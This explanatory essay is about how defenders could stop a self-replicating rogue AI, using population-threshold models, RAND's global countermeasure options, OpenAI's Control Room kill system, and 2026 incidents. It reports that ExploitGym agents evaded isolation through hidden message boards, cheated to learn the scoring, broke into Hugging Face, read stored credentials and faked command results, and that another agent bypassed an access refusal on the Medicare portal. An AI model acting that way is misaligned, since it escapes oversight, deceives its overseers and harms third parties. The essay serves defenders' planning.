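In 1932 the ecologists Warder Allee and Edith Bowen reported that goldfish survived longer in water containing silver when they were in a group than when they were alone. Biologists now call it an Allee effect when individuals do better in larger populations. *The spread of non‐native species* explains that when the effect is strong, a population below a certain size shrinks even in an otherwise favourable environment.

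Yeast growing on table sugar has such a threshold. The cells break the sugar down outside their membranes, and about 99% of the product drifts away to feed other cells. In the experiments in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, researchers repeatedly grew and diluted yeast cultures, and those that started with too few cells died out. Each dilution removed a share of the cells at random, much as defenders might remove copies of a rogue AI.

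Crawley and Tanaka apply the idea to AI agents. In their simpler model, where copies work independently, doubling the population doubles both additions and losses, so it either grows at every size or shrinks at every size. When copies cooperate on a joint attempt to add more copies, the population changes according to:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

- N is the number of copies, and τ is the average length of an attempt.
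- p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N copies succeeds.
- κ is now the average number of copies that a successful attempt adds for each existing copy.
- μ is, as before, the fraction of copies lost during one attempt.

The population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ, which they call p_crit. To find out how p depends on N, they treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Going one step deeper multiplies the number of paths by B, so a population with B times as many copies can search one step deeper in the same time, provided that the copies divide the work well. Each small increase in depth is assumed to solve the same fraction of the cases that have so far failed, at a rate ρ. The chance of failure then falls as a power of the population size:

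p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β), where β = ρ/ln B

Here N_ref is the size of a group that someone has tested, and p_ref is that group's chance of success. β is the collaboration gain, which measures how much extra copies help. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit and solving for N gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 copies succeeds in 10% of its attempts and would need 20% to keep up its numbers, so its failure rate must fall from 90% to 80%. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the population lowers the chance of failure by only 2.4%. The group would therefore need 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463, copies to sustain itself. This means that 500 copies of the model would grow in number even though a group of 16 would dwindle.

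Crawley and Tanaka were mainly concerned with testing before deployment. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once, whereas its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16. But the formula also applies to defenders. If losses rise by a quarter, p_crit goes from 0.20 to 0.25 and the threshold from 463 to about 2,900. Patching that reduced κ by a fifth would have the same effect, since only the ratio of losses to κ matters. Either change would make a growing population of 2,000 begin to shrink, without any strike.

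### Above and below the threshold

A strike has to remove only enough copies to bring the population below the threshold, where losses outpace additions and the survivors become collectively less capable as their number falls. With losses at their original level, the threshold is 463 copies, so defenders would have to remove about 23% of a population of 600, 95% of 10,000, or more than 99.5% of 100,000. Delay therefore increases the share they must remove if the population is growing. If a strike on 10,000 copies also permanently raised losses by a quarter, removing 71% would be enough.

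This could take a long time, though. Suppose κ is 1, so that a successful attempt doubles the population, and μ is 0.2. By Crawley and Tanaka's equation, a population of 400 copies at first shrinks by only 0.4% per attempt, and takes about 110 attempts to fall to 16. If an attempt takes an hour, the decline takes less than five days, but defenders would have to remove a fifth of all copies every hour. The decline takes more than two years if an attempt takes a week.

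If a strike stops just short of the threshold and leaves 500 copies, they start to grow again by about 0.2% per attempt. Growth speeds up as the population gets larger, so they need about 83 attempts to reach 1,000 and 134 to reach 10,000. Defenders would have well over a year to notice and remove a few dozen more copies if attempts were weekly, but a few days if they were hourly. The strike would still have helped in either case, but defenders who counted the copies soon afterwards could hardly distinguish 500 that were about to recover from 400 that were slowly dying out.

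Relaxing countermeasures after an apparent victory would be a worse mistake than stopping slightly short. If μ dropped from 0.20 to 0.15, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 82, and a remnant of 100 copies, far below the old threshold, would start to grow. For the same reason, defenders facing the 2,000 copies would need to maintain the extra pressure for 59 attempts to bring the population below 463. If they stopped sooner, it would recover. Restarting stored copies could also lift a shrinking population back over the threshold.

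### Whether a real population would have a threshold

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. The crucial number, β, is unmeasured for the task of adding copies. As a rough check, they fitted it to OpenAI's results for one, four and sixteen agents writing working exploits for known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, each from three data points. Because the formula uses 1/β as an exponent, that range makes an enormous difference to the example:

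| Collaboration gain β | Critical size if p_crit is 0.20 | Critical size if p_crit is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1,780 | 23,500 |
| 0.035 | 463 | 2,900 |
| 0.069 | 88 | 225 |

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. If extra copies partly duplicate one another's work, the threshold in the main example rises to about 1,700. If a bottleneck makes total useful work level off, a population with a low enough β shrinks at every size. Two sources describe limits like these, though neither is about breaking into computers. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding parallel agents on hard problems often brings rapidly diminishing benefits and may eventually bring none. Tanaka's laboratory found that large groups of agents can split into camps and perform worse than smaller ones, as reported in destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*

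Crowding could make a strike counterproductive. In a version of the model where copies unavoidably get in one another's way, the population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 copies. A population of 5,000 would shrink without intervention, but a strike that cut it to 1,000 would make it grow. Capable copies could probably avoid this problem by leaving some copies idle or splitting into separate groups, as Crawley and Tanaka note.

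A more serious objection is that copies may not need one another. In the Palisade test, a single copy of Qwen3.6-27B succeeded a third of the time. If each success added one copy, defenders trying to stop the growth would have to remove at least a third of all copies in the time one attempt takes. If attempts take an hour and defenders remove 10% of copies a week, μ is about 0.0006, and copies that succeed alone in one attempt out of a thousand will multiply. Real success rates could be much lower than in the test, though a critical population size exists only for copies too weak to spread alone but strong enough to spread together.

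The two arguments for early action therefore mostly apply to different populations. A population that grew from a single copy by doubling every three days has no threshold that defenders could push it back below, unless conditions have since worsened for it. If a population does have a threshold, it cannot have grown to that size from a few copies against current defences, so either somebody launched it at that size or defences were weaker when it was small.

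The model also assumes a fixed mix of copies, but a strike would probably remove the least capable copies first. If the survivors' p_ref were 0.12 instead of 0.10, their threshold would be about 244 instead of 463, so 300 survivors would grow in number, while 300 ordinary copies would die out.

The copies in the model also do not adapt as their numbers fall. Goldberg and Friedman (2021), in *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, simulated this for cooperating organisms and found that a threshold makes rescue less likely, because the adapted variant has to multiply before the whole population falls below it. In an invented example, 10,000 copies that halve every week reach the threshold of 463 in about four and a half weeks. An adapted lineage starting from one copy on the first day and growing by half each week would have only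 six members by then, too few to save the population. A faster decline leaves less time to adapt, which supports forceful action. But a copy that shared its discovery with all the others would not have to wait for its descendants to multiply, and one that learned to work alone would escape the threshold.

If copies compete for machines more than they help one another, competitive release would also work against the defenders. *An integrated integral projection model* predicts that even 2,800 traps set all year would leave a stable population of European green crabs at a quarter of its untrapped size. *Trapping Callinectes sapidus (Atlantic Blue Crab) in the Mediterranean* reports that green crabs often rebound even where trapping has been most intense.

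Pushing a population below its threshold and letting it die out has been tested fairly directly, though only in simulation. Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?*, modelled stoats on an island in New Zealand after trapping had left six. They simulated scattering decoys that smelled of potential mates, to make it harder for the animals to find one another, and ran each scenario 400 times. Over three years, the stoats died out in 2.5% of runs with no further action and in 5% with decoys alone. Continued trapping raised this to 57%, and trapping with decoys to 64%. Both gains from the decoys are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

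Stoats are hard to eradicate because a pregnant female can found a new population without a mate, just as a single copy of a rogue AI that can replicate alone could restart a lineage. Even with six animals left and conditions chosen to favour the decoys, most of the eradications depended on the traps staying in place.

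## The means of overwhelming action and their costs

Nobody has a tool that can cover a rogue AI's copies in many countries the way traps can cover a whole island, and the proposals for striking every copy at once are untested. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American think tank RAND, examines three of these proposals: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI sent after the rogue AI. Vermeer told Vox that people often suggest "wild options" like these as if they were workable.

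Vermeer chose three options that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably use alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes an AI that is far more capable than any in the replication experiments, can survive without human maintainers, and threatens people on a large scale. The paper's conclusions come from engineering studies and reasoning, since nobody has used any of these options against an AI.

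### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires and other conductors. The pulse's electric field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. That puts 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long, which could be enough to destroy small components connected to it. The field levels off near this value, so a bigger bomb would hardly strengthen it.

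Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal walls reduce the field tenfold, so the same conductor would receive 50 volts. Vermeer expects large computing facilities to be especially well shielded. Household devices probably have less protection, but they are scattered over whole countries, and each explosion produces a field above three-quarters of the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover, so even this strike would not hit all its targets at once.

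Long cables pick up more of the electromagnetic pulse than short ones, and a slower part of the pulse can damage power lines and transformers. The attack might therefore cut off electricity more reliably than it destroyed computers. Copies of the AI would stop running wherever the power failed, but those stored on the disks of surviving computers could start again when it returned. Meanwhile, people would also be without electricity and communications.

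Other nuclear powers also could not tell the attack from a nuclear first strike, and might retaliate. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for a useful attack could be met at once. If defenders know which data centres matter, cutting power to those data centres would do much less damage than the attack.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown is meant to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. It removes none of them. Vermeer considers three ways to do it, which defenders could combine:

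| Target | What defenders would need to control | What could keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Nearly all the largest international carriers, most of them probably outside the United States | Routes through smaller and private networks |
| The domain name system, which translates website names into numeric addresses | The 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers, nine of them American | Numeric addresses, and saved copies of the directory |
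| Physical connections | The 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables | Satellites, domestic lines, private cables and about a thousand smaller exchanges |

Networks learn routes to one another by announcing which addresses they can reach. If the largest carriers withdrew all their announcements at the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, though monitoring systems might automatically reverse the withdrawals.

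The domain name system would be easier to shut down, because the three foreign operators are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly to the United States. Most name lookups would fail after about a day. But this shutdown would probably do the least harm to a rogue AI. Vermeer thinks a clever AI could manage with numeric addresses alone. It wouldn't need to be clever, since Mirai found devices to infect by trying numeric addresses at random.

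Physical disconnection would be more robust but much harder. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect everything in time. Disabling the busiest exchanges and cables could still disrupt most traffic, which would hinder a rogue AI's large transfers much more than its small ones. The weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending them takes 72 minutes at 100 megabits a second and five days at one megabit a second. A five-kilobyte file of notes would arrive in a fraction of a second even at the slower speed. A badly degraded internet could therefore nearly stop copies of the AI from sending their weights abroad, but they could still share what they had learned about the defenders.

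Copies could also keep spreading within any local network that still worked. Defenders would need to find and remove them during the shutdown, without using the internet. The shutdown would disrupt banking, emergency services and the control of power and water systems.

### AI sent after the rogue AI

Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but it is the most speculative. One version, which Vermeer credits to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, is "digital vermin". These programs would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. The other is a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete rogue copies.

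Digital vermin could prevent competitive release by keeping machines occupied. An ordinary takedown leaves them free for a rival, as when Aisuru seized many of Rapper Bot's devices. But the machines' owners could not make much use of them while the vermin were there. To keep up with the rogue AI, the vermin would also have to modify themselves, and those that happened to be harder to remove would leave more descendants. If their makers could not switch them off, the vermin would be a second population of self-replicating rogue AI. Vermeer suggests building in a kill switch if possible, but treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find it and use it.

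A hunter AI poses a similar problem. To defeat a rogue AI, it might need as much independence as its target, and Vermeer suspects that this may be incompatible with human control. The hunter's main advantage is computing power, since defenders could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have only what it could steal. This advantage would be enormous against copies on household devices, because even millions of those devices match only a few dozen data-centre processors. It would be smaller against copies that had hijacked powerful servers.

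Vermeer assumes that the hunter would spread from machine to machine. It would be easier to control if it stayed in a data centre and cleaned other machines remotely, because its operator could switch it off in one place. It would still have to enter people's computers without their consent, and a mistake could delete their files.

### Cloud shutdowns, mass patching and address seizures

Defenders could also act against particular parts of the infrastructure. For instance, the big cloud companies could halt every rented machine with a powerful processor at the same time. This would stop the copies on those machines, even those using accounts that looked legitimate. It would not affect hijacked household devices, companies' own servers or cloud providers that refused to join.

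If 9,000 of 10,000 copies run on the participating companies' machines, halting those machines would leave 1,000 copies running. These would grow back to 10,000 in about 47 days if they doubled every two weeks, or in ten days if they doubled every three days. Halting a machine does not erase its disk, so companies would have to check each one before restarting it. Honest customers would have no service until then, so the shutdown could last only as long as they would tolerate it.

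Mass patching does less damage. In October 2026, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the web, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October, and some organisations took their websites offline as attacks increased.

But a patch released everywhere at once may not be installed everywhere. Microsoft issued the relevant patch four weeks before Conficker appeared, and the worm still infected millions of computers. Mass patching is therefore overwhelming only where machines update themselves automatically. It also works best against copies that all enter through the same flaw. A patch would have closed only some of the routes available to the worm in the Toronto experiment, which worked out a separate approach for each machine.

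Seizing web addresses helped against Conficker because infected computers had to look up an address to receive instructions. Copies of a rogue AI that carry their own model don't need instructions, so they would all keep running after a seizure. They might still use a fixed web address to share notes, and seizing it could be worthwhile because it would isolate them from one another and slow their learning until they agreed on a new address.

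### Stopping a model inside one company

The task is far easier when one company owns all the machines. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each research job gets an identification number from Control Room when it starts.
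2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room withdraws permission, and the engines refuse its later requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent answers, which keeps the engines from overloading Control Room with checks. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request. The system covers OpenAI's research computers, and the company has separate controls for the models it offers to customers.

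Each step of the Palisade chain took about 54 minutes, so a halt within 35 seconds could interrupt a model's attempt to replicate during the first step. But the 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop the job. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, in September, before OpenAI announced the system, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. That would have been enough time for two steps of the Palisade chain and most of a third.

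Control Room works because every request has to pass through a few engines that OpenAI controls. A copy that had installed itself on someone else's server would use an engine there, which would run without needing OpenAI's permission. Halting a job's output also may not stop programs the model has already started elsewhere. The company therefore needs to keep models from getting out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training its most advanced models without live internet access and using teams of its strongest models to look for ways out.

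Models inside OpenAI stop if Control Room goes down, whereas copies outside keep running if the defenders' systems go down.

Stopping is expensive even for a company that can do it with one command. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in 2026 while it improved security and monitoring, then kept its largest planned run on hold. It later stopped training and testing its most capable models for another 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI could choose what to stop and bore most of the cost itself, whereas defenders who shut down the internet or a large cloud service would impose the cost on millions of others.

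### Stored copies and published weights

A strike that stopped every running copy could still fail because of stored copies. The 54 gigabytes of weights fit on a cheap memory stick. Neither a network shutdown nor a hunter AI could reach a stick in a drawer, and the stick would probably survive an electromagnetic pulse because it has no power and no long wires attached.

The risk depends on how many stored copies survive and how often someone or something restarts one. If, hypothetically, 200 copies survive and each has a 1% chance per year of being restarted, the chance that none restarts within a year is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If only 20 survive, it is 82%. Searching for stored copies therefore reduces the danger even if defenders do not find them all. But backups add to the number unintentionally, because a company that restores its files after the strike may restore a rogue copy with them.

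Defenders have no list of everyone who has downloaded published weights, such as those of the Qwen models and some of OpenAI's. They could ask websites to remove the files, but this would not affect copies already downloaded.

A strike could still erase a rogue AI's stepping-stone adaptations even if the original weights are public. Suppose a lineage has run a public model for a year and saved what it learned about countermeasures in its notes. If a strike destroys all of the lineage's copies and notes, someone could download the model and start a new population, but it would begin without those lessons. The public version would also lack any changes the lineage had made by retraining its weights.

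Destroying all the notes could be harder than destroying the running copies. Files as small as the dental-clinic hacker's notes can sit unnoticed in an email account or an online document. A new copy started from freely available weights could then use what an old population had learned, if it knew where to look or someone gave it the files.

### Strikes that disable the defenders

A strike that leaves some copies running gives defenders time to find the rest before the population recovers. If a fraction f survives and the copies double every T days, the population needs T × log₂(1/f) days to return to its former size:

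| Share of copies removed | Recovery if copies double every 3 days | Recovery if copies double every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 days | 47 days |
| 99% | 20 days | 93 days |
| 99.9% | 30 days | 140 days |
| 99.999% | 50 days | 233 days |

Defenders cannot use this time if the strike also disables them. Suppose it removes 99.9% of copies but damages networks so badly that nobody can find or clean infected machines for 60 days. A population that doubles every three days would be back to its former size after 30 days, and could keep growing for another month if it had room. A population that doubles every two weeks would be at only 2% of its former size after 60 days, so the same strike would have been a considerable success.

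The calculation assumes that surviving AI copies grow as fast as before, but the damage would slow them too, since they need electricity, machines and network connections. The outcome therefore depends on whether the AI recovers faster than humans do. Vermeer warns that crippling human infrastructure would be counterproductive if the AI could carry on through shielded robots or restore itself from backups.

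Some of the strongest measures would also obstruct one another. Shutting down the internet would interrupt most patches and the reports that defenders exchange about infected machines. Hunter AI needs the processors that a cloud shutdown would turn off. An electromagnetic pulse could cut the power that every other measure needs. Defenders could, however, cancel passwords, repair a flaw, suspend customers and seize machines on the same day without this difficulty. Vermeer suggests sending in AI tools first, then shutting down the internet to limit further spread, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. Even in that order, the shutdown would cut hunters off from any copies they had not yet reached.

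Vermeer recommends planning and coordinating with partners before a crisis, and warns that an internet shutdown would do massive economic harm without resilience built beforehand. Such preparation would also make a large strike less likely to disable the people who must remove the remaining copies of the AI. However, resilient networks are harder to shut down and may be more useful to the copies that survive.

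Many of these measures depend on voluntary cooperation, which a strike could damage. More than a hundred address registries helped to block Conficker, many of them in countries that could have refused. If the United States seized the root servers without consulting anyone, other governments would have good reason to set up their own versions of the address directory. A second seizure would then affect fewer networks, even if the rogue AI had not adapted. Similarly, a cloud company that had cut off thousands of honest customers over a false alarm would probably demand more evidence before doing it again.

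## Detection, attribution and authority to act

To strike a rogue AI while it has only a few hundred copies, defenders must find it by then. Someone has to notice a sign of trouble, recognise what it means, trace it to its source and get an order to act from someone with the authority to give one. Two incidents with OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how long this can take. Neither was a case of rogue AI, because the agents were not copying themselves and OpenAI could have switched them off at any moment. A real rogue AI would probably be harder to handle.

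### Twenty-two days from alert to order

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

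OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives most of the dates:

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another messages on an internal software server, then used it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
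| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
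| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | A tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | The companies linked their investigations, and OpenAI told the public |

The order to stop came 22 days after the June alert. The staff who handled that alert had correctly identified both the test and the message board, so detection was not the main problem. But they did not see what they had found as a reason to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the message board or what it meant. OpenAI has since begun to write rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must report upwards and who can order a pause.

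After the July repair, agents got back on the internet through a different flaw within about a day of the test resuming. The research model behind most of the activity had been in training while the earlier message board existed, which may have taught it to look for another.

OpenAI's order also did nothing to end the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were involved.

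Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first shutdowns, and in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with that family of models, but on 29 July it found another version running. Defenders searching other people's computers should expect to overlook some models too, since a company can overlook one on its own.

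### Two halves of the evidence

Hugging Face knew quite early that AI agents had attacked it, but did not know whose they were. Its security system detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort through warnings. Other AI agents then helped staff reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Staff had first tried commercial models, but these refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run themselves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

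OpenAI had detailed records of its agents' actions but did not know that they had reached Hugging Face. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that it had seen the address of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Neither company had made the connection alone, and together they needed about a day to make it.

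If a rogue AI were running on hijacked machines, probably no developer would hold the rest of the evidence. Any records the copies kept might also be unreliable. METR found faked command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although all were small, obvious tests, and METR had to rely on AI to read most of the material. Defenders could not count on the agents to warn them either. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that a handful of agents considered telling OpenAI what was going on, but none did.

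### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around an access refusal on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's health insurance programme, and got into non-public files. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing old tests, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the incident. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September through a public mailbox meant for reports of software flaws, which further delayed the news reaching ministers.

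The OpenAI agent's Medicare breach went unreported for 84 days, in which time a self-replicating AI that doubled every two weeks would have multiplied 64-fold. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach for the first 54 days, and that the government's own systems never detected it. OpenAI says in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* that it spent the other 30 days "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a false report can also do harm. But this breach did little harm, because the portal held combined statistics and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. A company would presumably act faster on a more serious breach if it could tell at the outset how serious it was.

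### An attack without a culprit

Governments may have to choose a response before anyone has traced the attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times from the spring of 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Seven of the 50 participants had held such posts or still did, and the others were mostly analysts and government staff.

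In the first half of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attacks, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

The players' preferred response depended on the suspect:

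| Suspect | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move forces to deter or pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| Rogue AI | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

These plans conflict, because a country that has spent a week mobilising against China will have trouble asking China for help the week after. The players also found it hard to wait for proof, because uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action. They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better protecting power, water and military communications.

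Once they knew that AI was responsible, players in all four sessions wanted to attack it but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to setting off an electromagnetic pulse. They lacked a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, a list of the systems that were most important to unplug, and a way to shut those down without shutting down everything. They also wanted backups for essential services, and one group pointed out that they would need a communication channel the AI had not compromised.

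The exercise shows which problems experienced people notice, but it doesn't show what a government would do. Its designers also decided in advance that the AI would be almost everywhere by the second half, so the players never had the chance to act against a small population of copies.

### The outages of November 2026

Officials can also see an AI attack where there is none. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft's email, American air traffic control, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said on television that a contact in the technology industry blamed "the SI", short for superintelligence. The Trump administration uses this term for AI in general, though it sounds like a reference to a rogue AI. The contact thought AI-written repairs were overwhelming older systems. Mullin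 was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026).

In a preliminary report, Microsoft blamed its outage on a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July. The aviation agency traced its failure to old equipment that was overloaded by data traffic while a contractor was installing new routers, and reported "zero evidence of anything AI-related" (IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*).

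AI may still have contributed indirectly. *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patches for the PHP flaw that researchers using AI had found in October. If so, a defensive measure caused a failure that looked like an attack. Mass patching against a rogue AI could cause similar failures, which defenders might mistake for the AI's response.

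The number of failures made people suspicious, and people in the United States and Britain were already panic-buying generators, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026). Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind the failures but would not rule it out (Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'* (2026)). But if newsworthy failures averaged 1.5 a week, chance alone would produce a week with six or more about every four years.

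### How much evidence a strike needs

How sure defenders need to be depends on what a strike costs and what it can save. In this invented example, a forceful response costs $50 billion in disruption. If the threat is real, it averts 80% of a trillion-dollar loss, or $800 billion. The response pays on average if the probability p that the threat is real satisfies:

p > 50/800 = 6.25%

Suppose about 1 in 1,000 cases is a real threat, and a detector catches 95% of real threats but also goes off in 2% of cases where there is none. Among 100,000 cases, about 100 are real and 95 of those set off the alarm, while about 2,000 of the other 99,900 set it off falsely. Only about 4.5% of alarms are real, so a strike after one alarm would lose about $14 billion on average.

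Each alarm multiplies the odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. One alarm raises the odds from 0.001 to 0.0475. A second, independent alarm raises them to about 2.26, or a probability of 69%, which is far above the threshold.

A mild first step can provide that second signal. Defenders might isolate one suspect data centre and examine its machines, for instance, which would be worth doing whoever was responsible. Suppose this costs $1 billion and is as accurate as the first detector, and defenders strike only if it also indicates a real threat. The average results, in billions of dollars compared with doing nothing, are:

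| After the first alarm | Prior odds 1 in 1,000 | Prior odds 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | −14 | +208 |
| Take the mild step first, with no harm from the wait | +30 | +228 |
| Take the mild step first, but the later strike averts only 50% of the loss | +17 | +136 |

When the threat is improbable, the mild step is worthwhile even if waiting does considerable harm. In the middle column, it is better than doing nothing as long as the later strike still averts at least about a tenth of the loss. Waiting is harder to justify when there was already good reason to worry. In the last column, striking at once is better if delay would reduce the share of the loss averted to below about 73%, which a week's delay could easily do if copies double every three days.

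The 69% figure assumes that the alarms are independent. If whatever falsely set off the first alarm would also set off the second four times in five, two alarms raise the probability to only 5.3%, which is still too low to justify a strike. The six November outages likewise amount to fewer than six independent pieces of evidence if hurried patching caused several of them.

The threshold also depends heavily on the size of the loss. If a rogue AI could do $10 trillion of damage, a response would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.6%, and a single alarm would be enough to justify it. People who agree on the evidence could therefore still disagree about whether to act, because they expect different amounts of damage. But acting on every alarm would be hard to sustain. A detector run weekly would raise about one false alarm a year, and few governments could impose a $50 billion disruption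 every year and keep the public's support.

### Power over other people's machines

Defenders who are sure of a threat can still lack the authority to stop it. In July, OpenAI could halt its own tests and Hugging Face could cancel its own credentials. But the agents were also using a hijacked customer account at the cloud company Modal, so Hugging Face had to ask Modal to lock them out. All three companies were easy to reach and willing to cooperate.

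Governments have more power, but it is narrow. In the United States, a 2016 change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a single judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. In April 2021, the FBI used a court order to delete malicious programs from hundreds of privately owned email servers without first asking the owners, but it did not repair the underlying flaw. The FBI knew exactly what to look for, but defenders might not if each lineage of a rogue AI looked different. It is also unclear whether a warrant to clean hacked machines would cover halting every powerful rented computer, most of which would be serving legitimate customers.

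Criminal law is an awkward basis for action if no person intended the crime. Australia's task force on the Medicare breach is examining whether OpenAI's agent broke the law, and whether the law suits such cases. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks governments should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. Enforcement would give developers a reason to prevent escapes, but it would not by itself let anyone enter the machines an AI had escaped to.

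The players in RAND's exercise doubted that the American government could carry out a large shutdown even at home. The government would need companies to tell it what was happening on their networks and to switch off the equipment they had sold, much of which comes from abroad. Players in two sessions also worried about the security and civil-rights implications of building shutdown switches into so many products.

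An American warrant does not authorize investigators to enter a computer in another country, and the copies in the Palisade test passed through four countries in under three hours. The Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty, lets investigators access stored data in another member country without its government's permission only if the data is public or someone with lawful authority over it consents. China and Russia have not joined it.

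Players in all four RAND sessions wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. A channel could help either side warn the other sooner after discovering an escape, but it would not give either government authority over machines in the other's territory.

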